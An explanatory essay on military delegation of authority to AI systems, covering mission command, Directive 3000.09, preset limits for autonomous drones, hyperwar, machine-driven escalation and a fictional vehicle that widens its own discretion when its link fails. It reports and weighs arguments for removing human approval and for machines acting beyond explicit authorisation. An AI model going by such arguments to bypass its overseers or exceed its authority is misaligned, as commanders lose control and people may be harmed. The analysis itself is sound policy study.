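# How military commanders delegate authority to AI systems, and what would have to change

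## What command is, and what it means to delegate to a machine

A military commander delegates to an AI system by giving software, or a machine it controls, authority to make decisions that an officer or soldier would otherwise make. These decisions range from sorting reports in a headquarters to choosing which incoming missile to shoot down first. Armed forces delegate this way mainly because some attacks unfold faster than people can react, and because modern sensors collect more data than any group of people can read. But a commander is responsible for what the force does, and officers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much a commander can delegate to a machine and still be in command.

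Several terms in that dispute have narrower meanings in armed forces than in ordinary speech.

### Command, control and the staff

Command is the lawful authority to decide what a force will do, with responsibility for the result. Control means directing and adjusting the force while it carries out that decision. A general who chooses to hold a river crossing rather than counter-attack is exercising command. The officers who then shift the artillery, reroute supply columns and keep two battalions from firing on each other are exercising control. Soldiers usually combine the terms as "command and control", or C2, but a force can automate much of its control without delegating command. It can use software to keep drones from colliding, for example, but if software decides whether to attack, the force has delegated part of command.

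King (2019), in *Command in the Twenty-First Century*, draws on Wellington and Clausewitz to describe what commanders do. In his account, commanders anticipate, organise and motivate, but above all they identify clear, achievable objectives and judge the odds of reaching them. Software has obvious uses in anticipating and organising, but motivating has no clear counterpart when the subordinates are machines.

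A commander's staff is the body of officers who gather information, make plans and write orders for the commander. According to *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, general staffs grew more complex between the two world wars, as machines increased distances and sped up execution, and headquarters had more information to process. Over the same period, commanders moved away from the battlefield. A modern general therefore learns about a battle largely from the staff, so software that does staff work can shape the general's understanding without having any authority to make decisions.

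Staffs and units that have never met can work together because they share doctrine, the published principles and procedures by which a force trains and fights.

### Delegation and mission command

Delegation means giving a subordinate, human or machine, authority to make specified decisions while the commander stays responsible for them. International law has a similar rule, called command responsibility, which makes commanders answerable for crimes by subordinates that the commanders knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish.

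Western armies have a doctrine for delegating well, called mission command. Commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to decide how. The doctrine depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. For example, a captain might be ordered to seize a bridge by dawn so that the division can cross the river. If the enemy has blown up the bridge, the captain knows to look for a ford because the orders explained why the bridge was needed.

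Prussian generals developed mission command in the nineteenth century, under the name *Auftragstaktik*, mainly because new technology had made battles too fast and too spread out to direct from the centre. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, which recounts this history, objects to how people read NATO's definition of it as "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". Mission command delegates decisions, and the idea would be empty if it delegated only execution, because even the rigid Russian system of detailed command leaves execution to subordinates.

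That correction matters for machines because delegation to a machine starts when it makes a choice that the commander has left open. A guided missile only carries out the commander's decision, and no one would call it a subordinate.

New technology can also centralize command. A general with live video from every platoon can direct the platoons personally, and some officers in the 1990s expected digital communications to end mission command. Whether AI moves decisions down the chain of command or up to the top will depend partly on how armed forces choose to use it.

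### The decision cycle

Much of the argument about speed uses the OODA loop, a model of decision-making in aerial combat developed by John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist. Its four steps are observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot takes in information, works out what it means in light of training, experience and background, chooses a course of action, and carries it out. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. In Boyd's account, the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage because its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already passed.

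AI can be used at every step of Boyd's cycle. It can filter and merge sensor feeds (observe), highlight patterns and suggest what the enemy may do next (orient), compare options by simulation (decide), and steer weapons that respond within milliseconds (act). Boyd considered orientation central, and AI poses a particular risk there because models trained on past data can narrow the range of interpretations a commander considers. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt, makes this worse, and operators under time pressure are especially prone to it. A commander who still makes the decisions but relies on a machine for orientation may have delegated more than the organisation chart shows.

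### In, on and out of the loop

"Loop" has a second use, easy to confuse with Boyd's. A person is in the loop when they approve each action, and on the loop when they watch and can stop it. If no one does either, people are out of the loop. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, has three categories that roughly match these, though its definitions do not use the phrases.

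| Position | What the person does | Nearest category in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action | Semi-autonomous: the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected |
| On the loop | Watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous: the weapon selects and engages, and an operator can intervene |
| Out of the loop | Neither | Autonomous, without supervision: the weapon selects and engages with no further intervention |

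The match is loose. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which an operator aims at a chosen target and may not be able to call back. Within this category, an operator can also select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a given model.

A larger weakness is that all three positions describe only the moment just before the action. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) argues that military decisions are the outputs of a process, and that a force can give away much of its human control by changing that process, even if a person still makes the final choice. Its example is the decision point, a moment in an operation, fixed during planning, when the staff expects the commander to make a key decision. Because time will be short, the staff lists the possible courses of action beforehand, with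 the conditions for each, in a spreadsheet that US doctrine calls a decision support matrix.

Suppose a brigade's matrix has this entry: if enemy armour crosses the eastern bridge in strength, shell the far bank. Software scans the drone video and reports that armour is crossing in strength. The commander has a minute or two to consider the recommendation, and approves it. A person was in the loop, but days earlier a planner had decided how many vehicles count as "in strength" and listed two options rather than five. Months earlier, an engineer had chosen the images used to train the software to distinguish tanks from tractors, and set the confidence level required for an alert. If the column is a decoy, or a line of farmers fleeing on tractors, the mistake happened before the recommendation reached the commander, whose screen may show nothing that would prompt a second look.

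The essay makes a conceptual case and does not measure how often such errors occur. People such as the planner and the engineer still exercise judgement, but they do so earlier, and the commander may never have met some of them. Those who want a person to approve every strike will see a danger in that, while those who want commanders to settle the rules beforehand can answer that command belongs in these early choices, as long as commanders make them.

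### Three kinds of system

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions but does not carry them out. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System. The Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) describes it as a platform that analyses and merges sensor data to detect objects in real time.

An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator.

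AI agents that do staff work are newer and harder to classify. An agent is software that pursues a goal through many steps, using other programs along the way. If told to resupply a battalion, it might query the stock databases, draft a movement plan, request the lorries and revise the plan when a road closes. The agent is a decision-support system if an officer must send every request, and an autonomous system, though an unarmed one, if it can send them itself. Changing its permissions in a settings menu can therefore move it from one class to the other.

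Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, and it excludes cyber capabilities. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that this line is in the wrong place. They write that the software that merges the sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike selects the target, and the drone only carries out the strike. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in a headquarters, that can select and engage targets without a human operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* accepts that people routinely confuse the existing terms, along with the newer "agentic warfare", but favours tightening the definitions over replacing them. Bondar and Mande have the stronger argument about where the target is chosen. However,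 their wider definition would bring a great deal of headquarters software under a review process meant for weapons, and someone would have to decide where "directing force" stops and ordinary planning starts.

### From man-computer symbiosis to human-machine teaming

The idea of a new relationship between man and machine in command goes back at least to 1960, when the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider proposed what he called man-computer symbiosis. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work that insights and decisions depend on. He also wanted people and computers to control complex situations together without "inflexible dependence on predetermined programs". Adam Elkus points out in *Man, the Machine, and War*, published by War on the Rocks, that one of Licklider's examples was planning a battle on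 a slow computer.

The Pentagon funded work in this direction for decades. In the 1980s, its research agency began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year program to build battle-management software that would process combat data and help commanders make sense of it.

Robert Work, as deputy secretary of defense in the mid-2010s, made the partnership part of US strategy. His model was "centaur" chess, in which a computer searches through moves and a human player evaluates what it finds. Work hoped that similar teams would offset the technical gains of Russia and China. Human-machine teaming became the usual name for the approach, which the Atlantic Council (2023) defines as the use of AI and autonomous systems alongside human decision-makers, analysts and operators. Under this definition, the machine has "a degree of agency to make determinations", which goes beyond the clerical role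 Licklider had in mind.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which reported to Congress in 2021, linked this line of thought to mission command, the older doctrine of delegation. Its chapter *AI and Warfare* said that people would be able to delegate increasingly complex tasks to AI systems, and that in the near term armed forces would manage this through mission command. It added that the human-centred approach should remain the standard for the foreseeable future. The chapter's summary does not explain how a doctrine built on trust between officers would apply to software. By 2024, *Reimagining Command and Control*, from SCSP, a think tank that grew out of the commission, was predicting that AI would "blur the distinctions between man and machine".

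### What US policy requires

The central requirement of Directive 3000.09 is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive uses the word "judgment" rather than "control", and its glossary does not define "appropriate". A 2021 Congressional Research Service report noted that the phrase allows the level of judgment to vary with the weapon and the circumstances. The directive does not require a person to approve each engagement, and it does not ban any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the 2023 edition came out. There is a separate dispute over what the phrase means in law.

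The directive sets firmer rules on boundaries. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of commander and operator, or else break off or request further input from an operator. Time and area are preset limits, which a commander fixes before releasing a machine, along with its targets, prohibited actions and stopping conditions. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised defences against sudden or massed attack, such as Patriot and Aegis, can be exempt if they fire only at missiles or other objects. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in urgent cases.

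The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as recorded by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 text uses only "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it looks.

This version of the directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, which quotes the order, one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline fell in early September. A search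 found no revised text, so the wording here is from January 2023.

The pressure for speed comes from a strategy that the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued on 9 January 2026. It aims to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force in all its components. The strategy calls for wide experimentation with leading American models, the removal of bureaucratic barriers, investment in areas of American advantage such as computing and combat data, and a set of "Pace-Setting Projects" to show how fast the department can move (Department of War, 2026). There are seven of these projects (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). In September Hegseth ordered a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. By early December the project's leaders had set the first deadlines (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term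 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

Practice can differ from written policy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But a commander can hardly exercise judgement over a system if no one is monitoring it for changes in its behaviour.

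### Three proposals

There are three competing proposals for how a commander should delegate under these conditions. The first is to set limits in advance and let machines act freely within them. The second is to command machines as subordinates, giving them a purpose and limited discretion over how to achieve it. The third is to keep a person's judgement in each use of force. Ramos (2026) takes this position for close combat on the ground in *We Shot the Wrong People*, although he once authorised fire on the wrong location himself when every report he had pointed to it.

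## The case for setting limits in advance and letting machines act

A commander who sets limits in advance makes most decisions before the battle. David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan make a detailed case for this approach in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). They predict that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose".

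They give two reasons, jamming and speed, and the two justify different amounts of delegation.

### Jamming and speed

Electronic warfare can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. Petraeus and Flanagan report that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones expecting the enemy to jam the link, or feed it false signals, within minutes. When that happens, drones on both sides increasingly switch to their onboard software and continue until an operator regains control or the mission ends. The result depends on what the operators programmed before launch. Because no person can reach the drone while the link is down, a commander can't reserve the final decision for a person and has to choose between a drone that acts on earlier instructions and one that does nothing useful.

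Some advocates of tighter rules accept this point. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagements, but acknowledges that autonomy has real value where an enemy has cut communications.

One argument for letting machines act is speed. In a strike by remotely piloted drones, the staff works out the options, the commander considers them and issues orders, and subordinates pass the orders to the pilots. Petraeus and Flanagan expect machines to form units the size of a platoon or even a battalion, which would share information and coordinate without anyone in between. Such a unit could use an opening that closes before an opponent with remotely piloted drones has finished passing orders.

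In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, former Pentagon official Paul Scharre points out that squads generally have seven to fourteen members and that each level of an army combines three to five units from the level below. Human attention limits those numbers. AI systems don't share that limit and could coordinate hundreds or thousands of separately moving machines, so an army that required a person to approve each move would lose most of the benefit of that coordination.

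An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, puts the same idea in terms of Boyd's decision cycle. Software can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. The piece limits this argument to a specific class of decisions, starting with cyber defence, and favours keeping people in charge of most planning, intelligence analysis and logistics.

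Jamming justifies letting a machine act once its link has failed. The argument from speed, if right, justifies letting it act even while the link works and an officer can answer. A commander could accept the argument from jamming without accepting the one from speed.

The evidence for jamming is also much better, because both armies in Ukraine deal with it every day, while the claim about machine formations is a forecast. Petraeus and Flanagan mainly describe a Ukrainian attack near Kharkiv in December 2024, reportedly the first offensive by unmanned systems alone. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on Russian positions while drones watched and bombed from above, and Ukrainian infantry later took the ground. But people controlled all the machines, which did not communicate with each other. Pilots in separate places watched shared video and timed their actions by hand. The brigade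 lost no machines to jamming, which Petraeus and Flanagan credit to careful planning and disciplined communications. The attack is good evidence for unmanned warfare, but it doesn't test whether a force that waits for human approval would lose to one that doesn't. That depends partly on how much time commanders have.

### Autonomy from launch

Petraeus and Flanagan want armed forces to prepare for "autonomy from launch". Such a system carries out its mission independently from the start, not only after its communications link breaks. Unlike a cruise missile, which follows a planned path to a fixed place, it coordinates with the rest of its formation, responds to changing conditions, and chooses among the actions its commander has authorised. People watch its progress and can give it a new task or call it off while communications stay open.

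Little of this exists yet. According to the article, thousands of the millions of drones that people control remotely have AI-assisted targeting, and autonomy from launch is at a very early stage. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks autonomous drones among the Pentagon's hardest challenges in adopting AI.

Under this proposal, commanders would spend less time directing systems in battle and more time programming them beforehand. They would have to state their intent precisely enough for a machine to execute, which includes defining success, listing permitted and prohibited actions, and deciding what the system should do when it meets something nobody anticipated. Petraeus and Flanagan compare this to delegating to a trusted subordinate, but say software needs far more rigorous planning because it acts faster and may be out of contact. Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026) summarises a later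 article in which the two men say US training does not yet produce leaders who can do this.

In every type of conflict, they would leave it to people to decide when to escalate, how to deal with the population, and whether a strike serves or undermines the political purpose of the war. They write that no algorithm can determine whether a strike would create more enemies than it removes.

That last reservation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. If a formation may strike forty vehicles in a night without asking, nobody judges whether each strike serves the political purpose. The commander makes one judgement about all forty before launch, without knowing where the vehicles will be or who will be near them. This may be acceptable for tanks on an empty road. But a single advance judgement is worth much less in a counterinsurgency, where one bad strike can turn a town against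 an army. The article nevertheless predicts that autonomous formations will be useful there too.

### The corridor order

Petraeus and Flanagan give one example of a preset limit. A commander might authorise autonomous systems to strike enemy armoured vehicles moving within a defined corridor, but require human confirmation before they engage any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school.

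A working order would need much more than this. In the order below, those two rules come from the article and the other details are illustrative. A brigade is withdrawing across a river before dawn, and its commander sends a formation of armed drones to hold off enemy tanks.

| Part of the order | Content |
|---|---|
| Task and purpose | Stop enemy armour from reaching the river, so that the brigade can finish crossing |
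| Area | A corridor 12 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide along the valley road |
| Time | 04:00 to 07:00 |
| Targets | Enemy tanks and other armoured vehicles that are moving |
| Permitted actions | Search, track, share targets across the formation, strike |
| Human confirmation | An operator must confirm any strike on a target within 500 metres of a hospital or school |
| Prohibited actions | Striking parked vehicles, lorries, tractors or people on foot; following a target out of the corridor |
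| Lost link | Continue the task within these limits until the link returns or the time runs out |
| Unexpected conditions | Hold fire and report |
| Abort criteria | Return if an operator orders it, if the drone cannot fix its own position, or if civilian traffic enters the corridor |

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, these drones would count as autonomous weapons because the operator has chosen a class of vehicles rather than particular tanks. They are operator-supervised while the link works and an operator can step in, but they become unsupervised when the link fails, even though the drones themselves have not changed.

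The drone identifies a moving tank inside the corridor, measures a distance of 700 metres to the nearest school on its map, and strikes. No one approves this strike individually, because hours earlier the commander approved every strike that fits this description.

The order is not precise enough even for this case. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank driving towards the school covers 200 metres in 24 seconds. If the drone needs 30 seconds to reach it, the tank will be about 450 metres from the school when the warhead explodes. The commander therefore has to specify whether the 500 metres apply at the moment of decision or of impact.

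Suppose a tank is 400 metres from a school and the drone's link to its operator is working. The drone holds its fire and sends the operator an image and a location. The operator, who may know that the school has stood empty for months or that families are sheltering in it, can confirm or refuse the strike. There is little time to decide, because a tank travelling at 30 km/h on a road that runs straight past the school crosses the entire protected zone, 1,000 metres from edge to edge, in two minutes.

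If the system finds a tank 400 metres from a school after losing its link, two parts of the order conflict. The lost-link instruction is to continue the task, but the confirmation rule is to ask an operator, who can't be reached. A lieutenant in this position would probably work out what the commander wanted. Software will do whatever a programmer wrote for a request that gets no reply, and that programmer may have been thinking about network delays, not schools. So the commander has to state in the order what the system should do if the operator doesn't reply.

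If the drone must treat silence as a refusal, it keeps tracking the tank and requests permission again when the link returns. The school is safe from this drone, but the tank may reach the river while the brigade is still crossing. An enemy who works out the rule also has a reason to drive past schools and jam the area around them.

If the force treats silence as approval, it will stop the tank, but schools will lose their protection whenever the enemy jams communications. Petraeus and Flanagan tell commanders to plan for jamming, so a rule that lapses under it would protect very little. They insist that designers program fail-safes rather than assume them, but they don't specify one for this example. Treating silence as refusal is the only choice that keeps their rule intact. However, the force will then sometimes lose the target while waiting for human approval, which is the outcome their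 argument tells commanders to avoid.

A commander could add exceptions, such as allowing the strike if the tank is already firing on the brigade. Each exception requires the drone to recognise something else correctly in the dark, with nobody to check.

Preset limits also depend on what the machine can detect. A map of schools does not show the barn where pupils have taken shelter. A drone that receives false navigation signals could strike targets outside the corridor while its own calculations place it inside. The abort rule applies when a drone cannot determine its position, but not when it calculates the wrong position and detects no error.

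### Hyperwar

In the corridor order, people can still intervene whenever the link allows. Other writers expect war to become too fast even for that.

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, described such a war in "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. The American Security Project quotes their definition of hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, which makes responses almost instantaneous. Husain and Allen also described concurrency, in which machines would act in many places at once and make thousands of individual decisions after people had given only broad instructions.

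In a 2017 C4ISRNET interview, *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict*, Husain said one consequence is that training counts for less. Rich countries have long had an advantage because they can afford to train pilots for years, but an opponent could develop a skilled "pilot" in simulation and copy it into an older aircraft without a cockpit. That would pressure richer forces to automate as well.

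He also argued that autonomy could save civilians. A crew under threat may fire early to protect itself. An army can accept the loss of a machine, so it can program the machine to take greater risks, come closer, confirm the target and use a smaller weapon. This is one of the better arguments for letting machines act. It does not depend on speed, and even favours a machine that acts slowly.

Husain was more cautious in the interview than the definition of hyperwar would suggest. He left the decision to start a war to people, and expected that pulling the trigger might still require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict. He warned that too little human control too soon would compromise safety and transparency, while too much would leave a force vulnerable to faster enemies. His company sold AI, so he had a commercial interest in the technology, but he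 did not claim that the right balance was already clear.

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes much further in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026). He predicts that after 2030 AI will control military operations entirely, at least in the first decisive battles, and that any country which keeps people in the loop or on the loop will lose. Supervision fails, in his account, because when one force slows down so that a person can intervene, an enemy still fighting at machine speed destroys it.

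In the war Lacey imagines, software agents give the orders. Suppose a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 attacking one of them. A tactical agent reassigns some of the remaining 9,000. If the enemy destroys the whole swarm, a higher agent sends drones from elsewhere. If losses in the Taiwan Strait become too heavy, a still higher agent may move forces to another region or abandon operations in the Strait. People contribute the commander's intent, which would run to tens of thousands of pages and guide every decision for the rest of the war. Lacey calls it the first and last order the commander gives the system.

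Mission command relies on a short statement of intent, but Lacey describes a plan for every situation the staff can imagine. He accepts that intent and plan may become the same thing. His Taiwan example also shows how far his view is from Petraeus and Flanagan's. Giving up the Strait would be one of the most political decisions of a war, and Petraeus and Flanagan would reserve it for people.

Lacey's case rests on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning models that match or exceed people at every cognitive task. He expects it by 2035 at the latest, and argues that a system with that level of ability in warfare alone would be enough. As present evidence, he credits Maven Smart System with a fivefold increase in targeting speed and Anthropic's language model Claude with a further tenfold increase. He writes that together they made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes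 in Iran in 38 days (about 340 a day). But Maven is a decision-support system, so the figures are evidence that software can help forces strike much faster, not that people have become too slow to keep a role.

He also concedes that AGI systems may be brittle and fail when they encounter something outside their training data, and concludes that the United States will still need well-trained human forces for the fighting that follows. That possibility is a problem for the last order, because a commander with no way to issue another order couldn't correct a system that failed in the opening minutes.

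### Chinese writers on ceding decisions

Behind the claim that waiting loses is an assumption that the enemy won't wait. For American writers the enemy in question is usually China.

Elsa Kania studied Chinese-language sources on military AI for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which human thought could no longer keep up with combat. One of them, Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College, wrote in a passage Scharre quotes that the human brain "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines". People would remain planners, administrators and commanders with ultimate authority, but would not take part in each combat decision.

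In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and the match did much to shape these expectations. Kania reports that it led to high-level seminars in the PLA. Influential strategists took it as proof that AI could handle decisions as complex as those of war. The match was weaker evidence than they thought, because Go players see the whole board and the rules never change, whereas an enemy commander hides his forces and tries to mislead the machine.

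Chinese commanders may also have a different motive for delegating to machines. The PLA concentrates authority at higher levels, and its senior officers have used modern communications to bypass the ranks below them and direct units personally, a practice called "skip-echelon command". Kania suggests that AI could appeal to such officers as a way around subordinates they don't trust. Machines would then take over decisions mainly from junior officers, and senior officers could gain control. CSBA, another Washington think tank, likewise finds Chinese theorists who expect collaboration between people and machines to improve centralised decision-making.

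Kania's findings are nine years old, and she stressed that PLA views differed and that the PLA appeared to have no formal AI strategy at the time. CNA (2021), a research organisation, surveyed 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020 and reported that the PLA was thinking about a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. By 2026, according to Petraeus and Flanagan, China was investing heavily in AI for command, targeting and the coordination of forces, and the PLA had published doctrine on attacking an enemy's AI by corrupting its data and disrupting its algorithms. Such attacks would directly threaten preset limits, because those limits depend on the machine receiving accurate data.

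None of this shows that China has decided to take people out of battlefield decisions. In 2024 its government joined the United States in stating that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). The Cipher Brief piece asserts that adversaries are moving toward machine speed faster than the United States, but says only that they might remove people from the decision altogether.

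The fear of falling behind can still drive both sides. Kania found that PLA researchers developed many of their ideas by studying American programmes and worried about falling a generation behind. American writers now quote those Chinese ideas as a reason to hurry.

### Escalation between machines

Petraeus and Flanagan raise the most serious objection to their own proposal. If one side's autonomous systems attack at machine speed, the other side's autonomous defences may respond in kind, and within minutes the fighting could escalate in a way that no commander intended or authorised. They answer that commanders must keep control of decisions to escalate while delegating tactical execution.

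Preset limits are a partial answer. They restrict what each side's machines may do, but each commander writes them without knowing the other's, so actions that were each authorised in advance can form a sequence that neither commander authorised. Suppose one army's drones may strike any launcher that fires at them, and the opposing army's air defences may fire at drones and at the sites that launch them. A battery shoots down a drone near the border, and other drones destroy the battery. The opposing army's other air defences trace those drones to a launch site well inside the first country and hit it, and that country's defences fire back.

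Some limits could stop the chain of escalation. A commander could forbid fire across the border, require confirmation before strikes on launch sites and headquarters, or cap the number of strikes a formation may make before an officer renews its authority. These limits work because software can check a location or a count. Software can't reliably check whether an action is an escalation, because that depends on how another government will interpret it. A commander can list the obvious cases beforehand, but will not think of them all.

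The risk also depends on what the commander authorises as self-defence. Lacey would leave the decision to start a war with people, because false alerts have brought the world close to nuclear war before. Yet he would have military systems defend themselves without human authorisation if an enemy attacks first. A machine would first have to conclude that an attack has begun, so a false alert could still start a war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw an early-warning computer report an American missile launch, judged correctly that the report was false, and did not alert his superiors. Keating says he is the kind of person people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons. In the conventional war Lacey describes, nobody would have time to make that judgement.

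How dangerous this is depends on the response. A ship's defences waste an interceptor if they shoot at a missile that doesn't exist, but they may start a war if they also attack the supposed launcher. The exemption in US policy for supervised defences that fire only at missiles and other objects partly reflects this difference. But the opening seconds of the war Lacey describes combine the defence of friendly data systems with massive attacks on enemy ones, which removes the safer option of only defending.

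Scharre thinks a war beyond human control is unlikely in the near or even medium term. He worries that people might still choose whether to start a war but be unable to control its escalation or end it when they want to. A formation that stops after a set number of strikes or minutes would give them a chance to limit the escalation or end the war. But it might also stop while the enemy's machines are still firing, and Petraeus and Flanagan do not settle how much speed a commander should give up for that pause.

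## The case for commanding machines as subordinates with limited discretion

A rule that stops a formation after a set number of strikes applies whether or not stopping makes sense. A capable officer with the same orders would consider what the commander was trying to achieve. Some officers and researchers want to extend mission command to machines, which would give them limited discretion of this kind. How much discretion a machine had would depend on the task, the danger and the machine's track record.

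In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) work this idea out in detail. They want people to keep command while machines take over parts of control.

### Command without constant control

Their title alters "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates over autonomous weapons. They take the phrase to mean that an operator directly oversees a machine, with enough information to follow what it is doing and enough time to step in. Like Petraeus and Flanagan, they object that constant oversight fails when communications are jammed and slows operations. It also doesn't match how armed forces treat their own people, since a colonel who gives a captain a mission doesn't expect to approve every turn along the route.

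Hepworth and colleagues call their division of labour "human command, AI-supported control". A machine given a mission could also split it into parts and delegate them to other machines.

Hepworth and colleagues took the term "meaningful human command" from a 2023 paper by S. Kate Devitt, who used it for something closer to preset limits. Devitt proposed "advance control directives" that would list well-bounded actions for a range of scenarios, modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak. Hepworth and colleagues rely on the commander's intent instead, which leaves more for the machine to work out.

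### A rescue by machine

They illustrate the idea with a fictional rescue. An attack leaves a soldier unconscious and urgently needing surgery. Enemy air defences make it too dangerous to send an aircraft, and a conventional evacuation would take more soldiers out of the fight. The commander instead gives an autonomous ground vehicle a spoken order to deliver the soldier to surgical care. The order includes priorities and limits.

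The vehicle offers three routes. The route over open ground is the fastest, but the vehicle would be easy to see and could draw fire onto the rest of the unit. A track under trees is better hidden, though debris may block it. The third route is the best concealed, but it is slow and steep and could drain the vehicle's energy. For each route, the commander sees estimates of the journey time, the energy needed, and the chances of detection and breakdown.

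The commander decides how to divide risk between the wounded soldier and the unit. Open ground would protect the soldier at the unit's expense, and the concealed route would do the reverse. The commander chooses the track and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report immediately if its exposure rises above a set level. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle then repeats the mission and its limits back, as a human subordinate would.

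On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3% to the journey, so it informs the commander and carries on. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track. The detour would add 7%, so it asks the commander for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway and sends a second message explaining why. The commander receives this message when the vehicle is partway round, and approves the detour.

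On an hour's drive, the limit would be three minutes and the detour a little over four. Most officers would want a human driver to do the same rather than wait beside a tree with an unconscious passenger. But the order did not cover what to do if nobody answered, and the vehicle expanded its own discretion when the link failed. Hepworth and colleagues present this as a failsafe, in which the machine relaxes some constraints to serve the commander's intent.

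In the corridor order, by contrast, a drone that treated silence as approval would have removed the protection around schools. The same rule is easier to accept in the rescue, where the vehicle risks a short delay to help a soldier on its own side. Hepworth and colleagues say their approach extends to all military AI, but their only worked example is a rescue.

The vignette also shows that command and control are hard to separate cleanly. Choosing a detour looks like control, but this one increased the risk of a breakdown with a wounded soldier on board, so choosing it meant weighing one danger against another, which is much of what a commander does.

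### Five levels of authority

If a machine's freedom is to vary, someone has to decide when it changes. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a two-part essay from the US National Defense University, begins with what happens when nobody manages that change. Software first helps a person decide, then filters and ranks the options before the person sees them. As it proves fast and consistent, people question it less. Commanders may also judge the results of an attack with the same data systems that recommended it, so an error that led to a bad recommendation can also make the recommendation look right.

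The second part of the essay divides autonomy into five levels.

| Level | What the system does | The person's role | Main risk | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decides directly | Too much confidence in the output | Interpret and check the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, makes predictions, shapes plans | Keeps primary authority but relies on the system | Fewer options and early bias | Question the assumptions and the model |
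| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set parameters | Watches and can intervene | Passive monitoring | Set points for intervention and enforce reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within defined missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Responsibility spread across many people | Build in ethical constraints and accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Directs itself and adapts across complex environments | Keeps strategic oversight, away from the moment of action | Escalation and loss of clear command | Test before deployment and set limits in doctrine |

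When a brigade needs resupply, for example, software at level 1 shows which battalions are short of fuel, and at level 2 it ranks three delivery plans. At level 3 it sends lorries along approved roads and reroutes them while an officer watches. At level 4 it decides which battalion to supply next, within a mission that an officer authorised that morning. At level 5 it rearranges supply for the whole campaign as the fighting changes.

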